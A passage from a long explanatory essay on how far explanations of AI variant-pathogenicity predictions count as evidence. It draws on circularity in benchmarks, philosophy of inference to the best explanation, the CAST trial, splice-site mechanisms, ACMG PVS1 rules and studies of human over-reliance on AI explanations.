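Donate Weghorn's group at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona found this pattern in almost all of 50 leading prediction tools, including AlphaMissense, when it tested them on 13.5 million mutations in 6,659 human genes. The group published the results in *Mutation rate heterogeneity biases variant effect prediction and reveals genuine mutational robustness* (*American Journal of Human Genetics*, 2026). According to AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Prediction Tools May Misjudge Mutation Risks, Study Finds*, the tools probably exaggerate the danger of mutations in genes including those for DNA repair and sperm function, and probably understate it in genes linked to intellectual disability.

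The group tested whether common mutations really are less harmful, perhaps because genomes have evolved to tolerate the most frequent errors. They used laboratory experiments in which colleagues had made hundreds of thousands of mutations in 500 protein fragments and measured the damage. Common mutations were slightly less damaging, but the difference was too small to explain the tools' scores, which stayed skewed after the researchers corrected for it.

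Some of the tools' developers expect the bias to have only a modest effect on diagnosis. They think it is unlikely to change the reading of clearly damaging variants and would mostly reorder those with moderate scores. Weghorn also expects a gradual shift for most variants, though a few could flip from harmless to harmful. We can't tell from the study how the bias affects any one patient's result, because doctors don't rely on these scores alone. But many variants of uncertain significance have moderate scores, and reordering these could change how much evidence a score provides.

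An explanation based on conservation would not reveal the problem. The statement "This position has not changed across 100 species" could be true and accurately describe why the model made its prediction, but still be a poor reason to expect disease.

### Labels, tests and names from the same source

Test results can also look too good because of circularity, where the same or related data are used to both build and check a model. Researchers usually try to avoid the obvious form, which is testing a program on the variants it was trained on, but other forms are harder to remove.

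A prediction program's measured accuracy can be too high because laboratories use such programs when they classify variants. For example, a program might be right 80% of the time. Laboratories classify 100 variants, and for 60 of them they have decisive evidence from patients. For the other 40 they have little evidence, so they follow the program's score. The program's predictions later match 48 of the 60 classifications based on patient evidence and all 40 of the others. Its measured accuracy is therefore 88%, and the extra 8 points come from testing the program against classifications based on its own score.

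Rastogi and colleagues warn that this may already affect recent classifications, now that ClinGen lets some scores count as more than supporting evidence. They ask databases to record which evidence each classification used, so that testers could exclude variants whose classification relied partly on a prediction. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants*, which concerns inherited retinal diseases, points out that such tests measure agreement with ClinVar's labels, which can be wrong or change.

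Another form arises when new programs use the scores of older ones. *AnnotateMissense* (Muneeb and Ascher, 2026) describes a program that combines 303 features of each variant, including scores from earlier programs, some of which may have been trained on the same clinical databases that supply the test labels. In the ordinary test, the program trained on four-fifths of the variants and predicted the rest. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Without the features from tools trained on clinical databases, the best score was 0.73.

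Circularity does not explain all of that drop, because the earlier programs also contain real information about variants. A better check is the full program's performance on 298,353 variants whose classifications appeared in a newer release of ClinVar. It scored 0.76 on these variants, and laboratories had classified as benign about 15% of those it called pathogenic. Muneeb and Ascher say that even this check measures agreement with later labels.

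The names in an explanation can come from the same sources as the labels used to train and test the model. Suppose a protein database records a coiled coil in the woman's gene, and laboratories treat the whole stretch as critical. They classify several variants there as pathogenic, partly because of their location. A model trained on those classifications learns to give high scores in that stretch, and an annotation probe trained on the database learns to call it a coiled coil. Testers then compare the model with newer classifications, which laboratories reached by the same reasoning. The score, the explanation and the test labels agree, but they would still agree if the coiled coil mattered much less than the laboratories assumed.

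A cardiologist who checked the explanation by looking up the neighbouring variants in ClinVar would find support that seemed independent. To avoid circular reasoning, the cardiologist would need evidence that didn't depend on how ClinVar classifies variants in the region, such as a family study or a measurement of whether the two chains still pair.

### How far better tests have helped

Researchers know about these problems and have made some progress in designing them out. Rastogi and colleagues tested programs only on variants classified after the programs had finished training, and left out variants at the same positions as older classified ones. Several programs still did well, and the programs that did best overall tended to do well on the gene-balanced set too. So the predictions still have some value, even though the bias inflates the performance figures.

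When a dataset mixes types of variant, it helps to test each type separately. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, which introduces a recent DNA model, evaluates missense variants separately. Separate testing can change which tool a laboratory should choose. *Assessment of ability of a DNA language model to predict pathogenicity* reports that GPN-MSA, an earlier model from the same line of work, generally did worse on protein-changing variants than programs designed for them, although it can score variants anywhere in the genome. That test used common conditions, so the ranking of the tools might differ for rare inherited diseases.

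Laboratory measurements make it possible to avoid clinical labels. In 2025 Livesey and Marsh compared 97 predictors with deep mutational scans of 36 human proteins, partly to avoid circularity. Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues went further by training a family of programs, FuncVEP, on functional data instead of clinical classifications. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes how they combined experimental results with variants from the literature and a set of presumed benign variants, and balanced the numbers within each gene so that the gene alone would be a poor predictor of a variant's effect.

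Geno'X's *Missense variant interpretation* (2026), a summary of the published paper, reports that FuncVEP did better than 48 existing predictors. Its accuracy was 84.6% on functional benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for earlier programs, and 92.4% on clinical benchmarks, compared with 90.1%. The clinical result is more informative, because a program trained on functional data has a natural advantage in functional tests. The clinical error rate fell by about a quarter, from 9.9% to 7.6%, which still left roughly 1 variant in 13 misclassified. Functional data are also an uncertain guide to disease, because a variant can disturb a protein without making anyone ill.

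Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, notes that clinical databases hold very few variants in promoters, the stretches of DNA where a gene's activity starts, or in regulatory regions far from any gene. Even a careful test can therefore show little about a model's accuracy there, however well the model does elsewhere. Most models also look for lost function, so they tend to miss variants that make a protein do too much or interfere with its normal copies. Brandes still thinks predictions have improved enough to deserve a more central place in the rules for classifying variants, but concedes that users have little guidance on when to trust them.

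Remedies for explanations themselves are further behind. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers run at least three explanation methods, compare each with random importance scores, and report results for every test sequence, not just a few good ones. None of this requires a laboratory, but 86% of the papers in their survey used only one method, so most published explanations have not passed even these checks.

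### Why a faithful explanation can't rule out a fault

A faithful explanation can reveal a crude rule, as it did for the score that depended on the edge of the DNA window. If an explanation showed that the program in the invented table had used only the type of variant, a doctor would see that the program had no information specific to this variant. If an explanation showed that the woman's score of 0.92 came almost entirely from features of the gene, her cardiologist would learn that nearly any change in that gene would have scored about the same.

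The cardiologist learns much less from an explanation that shows nothing wrong. One reason is that each explanation covers only one prediction. If a model relies on an irrelevant cue for 5% of its predictions, a person who reads 20 faithful explanations has a 36% chance of never seeing it. Another reason is that a feature's label may be more specific than what the feature detects. A feature named after SP1's motif might respond mainly to a high share of G and C, and an explanation that used the name would look like sound biology.

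High accuracy doesn't show that a model's explanations are right. Some people argue that it does, because a model that predicts well must have learned the right biology. Zhou and colleagues reply that the mix of letters in a sequence can predict many outcomes without causing them. A model that relies on this mix could pass its tests and then fail on a sequence where the usual link between the letters and the biology doesn't hold.

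Faults are hardest to see when they involve something the model doesn't represent at all. For example, two variants might each be at a position that has never changed across the species compared, with mutations common at the first position and rare at the second. The lack of change is strong evidence that the first variant is harmful, but hardly any evidence that the second is. A model that ignores mutation rates gives both variants a score of 0.92 and explains both scores by conservation. Both explanations are faithful, but because they are identical, the cardiologist would need a map of mutation rates to tell which variant is which.

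## Is a plausible biological mechanism evidence?

The cardiologist might like the sentence about the coiled coil because it describes a mechanism, a series of steps by which the variant could cause heart disease. Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it would explain so much, so the sentence's appeal may have little to do with the model. A mechanism's value as evidence depends on whether anyone has checked its steps. Doctors once relied on a mechanism that nobody had fully checked, and prescribed drugs that more than doubled their patients' death rate. A well-checked mechanism can earn the highest rating in the rules for classifying variants.

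### Inference to the best explanation

When an astronomer sees that a star's light has shifted towards red, she concludes that the star is moving away, because that would best explain the shift. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, says scientists commonly infer the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain their evidence. The red shift is then both what is explained and a reason to believe the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from its predicted orbit. Two astronomers thought an unseen planet would explain this better than a failure of Newton's theory, and observers soon found that planet, Neptune.

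Lipton distinguishes the most likely explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. For example, the statement that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. On his account, scientists treat loveliness as a guide to truth, and information about a mechanism is one thing that makes an explanation lovely. If he is right, the coiled-coil explanation deserves some credit for describing how the harm would occur.

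His main example comes from medicine. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why childbed fever, which was often fatal, struck mostly in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. Explanations that applied equally to both wards couldn't account for the difference. Medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in that ward, and did not examine women in the other, so Semmelweis inferred that the students were carrying an infection. When he had them disinfect their hands, the fever subsided. His explanation accounted for both the difference he had observed between the wards and the drop in fever he produced by changing the students' routine.

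The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who pointed out in 1989 that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot". A doctor might have three explanations for a patient's symptoms, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. The leading one is twice as likely as its nearest rival, but there is a 65% chance that the doctor hasn't considered the true explanation. Adding "none of the above" guarantees that the list contains the truth, but this option predicts nothing in particular, so it is hard to compare with the others.

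Many replies to the bad lot objection change the rule. Lipton would accept the best explanation only when it is also good enough, though philosophers have no agreed standard for that. Another version lets us conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, requires people to have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations first, so they can draw the inference only late in an investigation. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls such replies revisionary and contrasts them with replies that reject the objection as fallacious or misguided. The woman's cardiologist would fail Davey's test because the software wrote only one explanation.

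### What would the coiled coil explain?

The astronomers had measured the orbit of Uranus before they looked for an explanation, but nobody has yet observed that the woman's variant causes disease. The coiled coil therefore explains the model's score, not a known effect of the variant. Her thickened heart does need explaining, but the software had no information about her heart and didn't compare the variant with other possible causes, such as high blood pressure or a variant in a different gene.

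Lipton's work also suggests that we can do better by looking for contrasts. Untreated syphilis can lead to paresis, a form of partial paralysis. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones didn't, this can explain why Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't. But it can't explain why Smith has paresis and Doe doesn't if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

The woman's family could provide such a contrast. Suppose her brother also has a thickened heart and carries the variant, while her two healthy older sisters don't carry it. Each sibling had a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, so if it is benign, the probability of this pattern is 1 in 8. If the variant always causes the disease by her sisters' age, and nothing else in the family does, the pattern is certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, which is moderate evidence that the variant causes the disease. If the sisters carried the variant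 too, the sentence about the coiled coil would sound just as sensible, but the variant would no longer explain why only two of the four siblings are ill.

Explanations may also help set the prior. In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipton argued that people who use Bayes' theorem should let explanatory considerations guide their starting probabilities. A laboratory could then start slightly above 10% for a variant with a credible mechanism. But it would need to know that variants with such mechanisms are more often pathogenic, and it couldn't count the mechanism again as a separate finding.

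### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public record, reports that 8% to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm failed. Some drugs could suppress premature beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. A pilot study of 500 patients gave encouraging results but was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

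The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the full trial in 1987. Each patient first took one of three drugs openly, and patients entered the main comparison only if the drug suppressed their premature beats. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 (75%) entered it, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

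In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. In the preliminary results, 4.5% of patients on the drugs had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo, so the drugs had increased the events doctors hoped to prevent. The researchers stopped the third drug, moricizine, in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

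The drugs had suppressed premature beats in every patient who entered the trial's comparison, so that part of the reasoning was sound. Premature beats also did predict sudden death. The mistake was to assume that suppressing the beats would remove the danger, and that the drugs had no other important effects. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports a later explanation, that the deaths resulted from scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. This mechanism is also plausible, but doctors settled on it after the trial had recorded the deaths.

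The trial enrolled only people who had survived a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly, extending it without direct data to other heart conditions, including diseases of the heart muscle like the woman's. The drug may well be dangerous in those conditions too, but that conclusion also relies on an untested mechanism.

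### From altered DNA to disease

An explanation of a variant has a similar structure. The altered DNA changes a molecule, the molecule changes how a cell works, and the cell's failure causes disease. The whole chain can be improbable even if each step is likely. If the woman's variant has an 80% chance of breaking the coiled coil, a break has a 70% chance of weakening the muscle, and weakness has a 60% chance of causing disease, the chain has a probability of only 34%, though the variant could still cause disease in some other way. More detail makes a story more satisfying, but each added step is another way for it to be wrong. Van Fraassen uses the same logical point to argue against inferring the best explanation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that the point clearly applies only when one account extends another, as each added step does here.

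Geneticists have measured how often such a chain of causal steps fails in one case where the first step looked almost certain. In splicing, a cell cuts introns out of a gene's transcript and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Nearly every intron begins with the letters GT, which form part of the splice donor site. A variant that changes the T to a C, written +2T>C, should destroy this site and prevent normal splicing. Laboratories have generally classified such variants in disease genes as pathogenic.

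However, about 1% of human introns naturally begin with GC, and cells splice them correctly. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2019) estimated in *First estimate of the scale of canonical 5' splice site GT>GC variants* that 15% to 18% of +2T>C variants still allow cells to make some normal transcript, from 1% to 84% of the usual amount. The estimate combines 45 variants known to cause disease with 103 made in the laboratory.

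Llinares-Burguet, Sanoguera-Miralles and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of functional noncanonical donor splice sites by +2T variants*, tested 18 of these variants in three genes linked to breast cancer. Fourteen produced no normal full-length transcript. In the other four, that transcript made up 80.5%, 60.7%, 13.8% and 3.8% of all transcripts. The researchers classified the two variants with the highest percentages as likely benign.

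The next link, from molecule to cell, depends on how much normal transcript a cell needs. The variant with 13.8% normal transcript is in BRCA1, and in a separate experiment it behaved as if the gene's product were lost. The prediction that it would abolish normal splicing was false, but the prediction that it would harm the cell seems to have been right. Nobody had established how much normal transcript a cell needs from PALB2, another of the genes, so Llinares-Burguet and colleagues counted any result between 10% and 90% as evidence neither for nor against harm.

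The last link, from cell to disease, can also fail. ATM is one of the breast-cancer genes in that study, and *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP variant curation guidelines* says that healthy carriers of its disease-causing variants are to be expected in the general population, because not every carrier becomes ill. A mechanism may also fail to predict which disease follows. *The Basis of Diversity in Laminopathy Phenotypes Caused by Variants* examines four variants in one splice site of the gene LMNA, where variants lead to different conditions. All four produced the same main altered transcript, which lacked only nine letters, enough to code for three amino acids.

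Even a direct test of splicing can give a misleading result. In *Splicing Outcomes of 5′ Splice Site GT>GC Variants That Generate Wild-Type Transcripts*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021) retested 20 variants already known to allow some normal splicing, using minigenes, which contain only a short piece of the gene. Fourteen of the 20 produced normal transcript in one type of minigene, but only 8 of 18 did in another, so the surrounding DNA evidently affects the outcome. Six of the 20 variants had originally been reported as causing disease, so a variant that allows some normal splicing isn't necessarily harmless.

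Variants that disrupt a splice site nearly always have the effect expected from the mechanism. *Evidence-based recommendations for application of construct-based splicing data in clinical variant classification* covers 155 variants that disrupted the two intron bases next to an exon, at either end of the intron. All but one, a +2T>C variant, reduced the normal transcript by at least 80%. A laboratory can therefore rely on the general rule if it treats +2T>C variants separately.

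### When a mechanism counts as very strong evidence

The ACMG/AMP rules give one kind of mechanism a great deal of weight. A criterion called PVS1 applies when a variant should destroy a gene's product, for example by creating an early stop signal, disrupting a splice site or deleting part of the gene, and loss of that product is known to cause the disease. PVS1 counts as very strong evidence, which raises the probability that the variant causes disease from 10% to 97%, if 10% is the prior. A laboratory can apply it without seeing a second patient or running an experiment on the variant.

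PVS1 gets this weight from earlier observations of the gene. *Recommendations for interpreting the loss of function PVS1 ACMG/AMP variant criterion* (Abou Tayoun, Pesaran and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions for using it at full strength. Strong evidence must link the gene to the disease, and more than 10% of the variants associated with the disease must be loss-of-function variants. At least three of these must count as pathogenic without PVS1, so that the criterion doesn't support itself, and they must lie in more than one exon, in case one exon is dispensable.

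PVS1 counts for less when there is less evidence about the gene. If researchers know of only two such variants, but mice without the gene develop the disease, PVS1 drops to strong evidence. With only one of those two findings, it drops to moderate. If nothing shows that losing the gene's product causes disease, the variant earns no points under PVS1, even if it completely disables the gene.

Other exceptions depend on where the variant falls. Cells usually destroy a transcript that contains an early stop signal, so they make little or no protein from it. They generally don't destroy it if the signal is in the last exon or in the last 50 letters of the exon before. The cell may then make a shortened protein that still works. Abou Tayoun and colleagues treat such a variant as strong evidence if the missing part is known to be critical or makes up more than 10% of the protein, and as moderate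 evidence otherwise. PVS1 doesn't apply if loss-of-function variants in that exon are common in the general population, or if other biologically important versions of the transcript leave the exon out.

The loss of a gene's start signal usually counts as moderate evidence at most that a variant causes disease, because cells can often start making the protein at another signal nearby. DICER1 has three possible replacement signals, and an expert panel does not allow PVS1, the criterion for variants predicted to destroy a gene's function, to be used for its start-loss variants at all. *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines for Germline DICER1 Variant Curation* also reports that laboratory data included several carriers of these variants with none of the associated conditions.

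The weights still involve judgement. Abou Tayoun and colleagues did not calculate a separate ratio for each type of variant, and they say the 10% cut-off for missing protein is a consensus that needs data. When seven expert groups tried the rules on 56 variants, they agreed with the strength for 50 and wanted a higher one for the other six. The loss-of-function label may also be wrong. *Advanced variant classification framework reduces the false positive rate* covers 1,113 variants from a population database, all in genes for recessive diseases, that a standard filter had labelled as high-confidence loss of function. It reports that 27.3% of them probably don't destroy the gene's product. The share should be lower in patients who have the matching disease, because more of their variants will be real causes.

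The woman's variant doesn't qualify for PVS1, because a missense variant leaves the protein at full length. Even a variant that destroyed the protein might not qualify in a gene like MYH7, where most disease-causing variants are missense. Some diseases arise because an altered protein interferes with the normal one, and making no protein from that copy of the gene may do less harm. Researchers would have to establish that breaking the coiled coil causes disease in other patients, and that her variant breaks it, before giving the coiled-coil explanation similar weight.

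### Do causal claims in medicine need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a causal claim in the health sciences, scientists need both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. A correlation alone can mislead, as when places with more storks also have more births. Evidence-based medicine, by contrast, ranks statistical trials above evidence of mechanisms. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, including Russo and Williamson, argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that the two kinds of evidence complement each other and that neither is inferior.

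Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, disagrees that establishing a cause requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for pain for a century before anyone identified how it worked. Russo and Williamson point out that doctors rejected Semmelweis's findings partly because no theory of germs was available to explain them. Howick sees the same history as a reason not to require a mechanism, because many mothers and babies would have lived if doctors had acted on the comparison between wards.

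A conclusion can be wrong even when both observational studies and a plausible mechanism support it. Studies of women who took hormone replacement therapy found fewer deaths from most causes, and biologists could explain how oestrogen might protect the heart. In 2002 a randomised trial found that the treatment was harmful, at least for women over 60. The earlier studies had also found that women who didn't take hormones were more likely to die by homicide. Hormones could hardly have prevented those deaths, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

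Howick argues that we can reject a weak trial's result without appealing to mechanism, even when the claim is absurd and a mechanism seems most necessary. In one trial, people prayed for patients who had been in hospital years earlier, and the prayed-for group turned out to have had slightly shorter stays. Most people would reject this result because nothing could make a prayer work backwards in time. Howick would reject it because the effect was tiny and testing several outcomes makes a chance finding likely. If good trials kept finding the same result, he says, we should remember Semmelweis and become less sceptical.

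Some of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of a mechanism. Williamson told Howick that he meant evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, which a randomised trial could itself provide. Howick objects that this comes close to assuming a mechanism whenever a trial finds an effect, so it is hard to see what requiring evidence of a mechanism adds. On either view, a plausible mechanism isn't enough. Russo and Williamson want evidence that the mechanism is real, and Howick says that even a true description of a mechanism isn't evidence until someone can infer from it what will happen to the patient.

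Howick thinks mechanistic reasoning is sometimes enough without a trial of the final outcome. For example, a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Doctors had good evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and the mechanics of breathing imply that a wider airway lets in more air. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and the patients' breathing improved. The woman's case lacks comparable evidence, because nobody has yet observed whether her variant breaks the coiled coil.

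## Do people mistake explanations for evidence?

People often mistake explanations for evidence. In experiments, people who read an explanation of a model's prediction usually become more willing to accept the prediction, even when it is wrong. The woman's cardiologist would probably feel surer about the variant after reading about the coiled coil. People make better decisions when an explanation lets them check the answer themselves, but most explanations of predictions don't allow this.

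### Explaining something makes it seem likelier

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews psychological studies and concludes that people become more confident that a possibility is true after explaining or imagining it. In a typical study, researchers ask some participants to explain how a hypothetical outcome might come about. Those participants then rate the outcome as more likely than other participants do.

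According to Koehler, the effect arises because a person who is explaining something temporarily assumes that it is true and asks how well it would account for the facts. While the person holds this assumption, it affects how they frame the problem, weigh evidence and look for more information, and they give less attention to the alternatives. Any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true should therefore have the same effect.

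The cardiologist does a task of this sort when she follows the sentence about the coiled coil. She has to suppose that the change breaks the coil, then consider whether a broken coil could lead to a thickened heart. It could, but she may never ask what she would expect to see if the variant were harmless. The effect on her might be weaker than in the older studies, because she is reading an explanation and many of those participants had to come up with their own. Tešić and Hahn describe the finding more broadly, as an increase in confidence when someone explains an event, and note that simple explanations are more convincing.

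### Clinicians and biased models

Explanations should be most useful when a model relies on something irrelevant, as when the cardiologist learns that a score depends on the edge of the DNA window. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to see six AI predictions with or without explanations. They had deliberately biased some of the models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations marked the parts of an image that a model had relied on, which for the biased models included irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80.

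According to Patient Safety Learning's page of the same title as PSNet's (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw ordinary predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. Explanations did not undo that drop. The clinicians had the information that should have warned them, but they either missed it or didn't see what it implied.

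Explanations of sound models may not add much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. Even a real gain might have come from looking at the scan again, since the neurosurgeons saw the three versions in that order.

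*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

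Explanations may still help in some cases. The results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. They suspect that people's own ability matters more. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when the AI is wrong. The cardiologist can't tell from a DNA sequence whether a new variant is harmful, so for this task she is more like the people judging hotel reviews.

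### More agreement with right and wrong advice

An average effect near zero can hide two larger, opposite effects. If explanations make people agree more with all of an AI's advice, people will make more correct decisions when the AI is right and more mistakes when it is wrong. Researchers call the second effect over-reliance, and to detect it they have to count the two kinds of case separately.

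In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 cars, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars in the pool. Half the participants also saw explanations of the advice. Those who saw explanations followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

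Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but participants hardly got better at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, people followed 69.9% of the correct advice and 60.0% of the wrong advice, so they were 1.17 times as likely to follow advice when it was right as when it was wrong. With explanations, they were 1.20 times as likely. Accuracy improved almost entirely because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right about only a quarter of the cars, and people had followed its correct and wrong advice at the rates observed, explanations would have slightly lowered their accuracy, from 47.5% to 46.9%.

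Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one from the car's photographs and one from its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments agreed. But people followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't make them more careful. The cardiologist could make a similar mistake by treating the sentence about the coiled coil as a second opinion on the score.

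### Explanations compared with sources

A system can also show people the documents that bear on a question and let them work out the answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with giving people an explanation. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, ten passages from Wikipedia, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for each side.

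Explanations and passages seemed about equally good. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% with neither. Explanations were also much quicker to use, at 1.0 minute per claim against 2.5. But the results look different when they are divided by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got right | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong |
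|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for each side | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Passages alone did not lower accuracy in this way. Adding them to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but each group had only 16 people and the difference was not statistically significant. Showing arguments for both sides prevented the drop but made people less accurate on claims where the explanation was right, because ChatGPT could often argue persuasively for something false. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people could have done better than the explanation group's 74% by accepting them all.

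That experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Readers don't necessarily get better at noticing mistakes when a better model makes fewer of them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same basic problem with answers from a newer model, GPT-4o. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with AI answers that were wrong half the time by design. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

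| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. (With nothing to go on, people agreed more with the wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

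The sources were all real and mostly accurate, so the experiment tested the effect of good sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered links but opened none. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

People read far more when the documents are easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents on the same screen as each AI prediction, one click away. The 208 participants had to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for all eight claims.

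In this setting, explanations didn't significantly increase over-reliance. People relied on 35.5% of the wrong predictions when they had no explanation, 39.5% when the AI explained its verdict and 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty. All the participants could open the documents, so we can't be sure whether access to them kept over-reliance down. But explanations did make people read less, and some evidently used the explanation in place of the evidence. Of the participants without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

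### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a theory that would account for many of these results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Here, "helps" means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

In their main example, an AI predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

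Fok and Weld compare this to computing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, someone might have 20 points, some of them joined by lines, and want to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are $3^{20}$ possible colourings, or about 3.5 billion, and a simple search may have to try a huge number of them. But anyone who receives a finished colouring can check it by looking at each line once, regardless of how it was found or whether the person who supplied it is usually right. For the same reason, Fok and Weld think that the faithfulness of an explanation is largely irrelevant to a single decision.

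Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if people can check its answers. Suppose a person can solve 80% of problems alone and an AI can solve 10%, and that the AI's successes are spread evenly over the problems. The person can always tell whether the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves. Together they get

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82,$$

or 82%, which is better than either alone.

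Checking an AI's explanation can often confirm its answer but not disprove it. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, the path to one exit is little help. Fok and Weld expect people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit.

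To support the theory, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and usually showed only which features had influenced the model's output. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, without an explanation. In the remaining five results, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone every time.

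The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld developed the theory to explain existing results, and they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. Classifying the explanations before running the experiments would be a fairer test.

### When explanations have helped people catch errors

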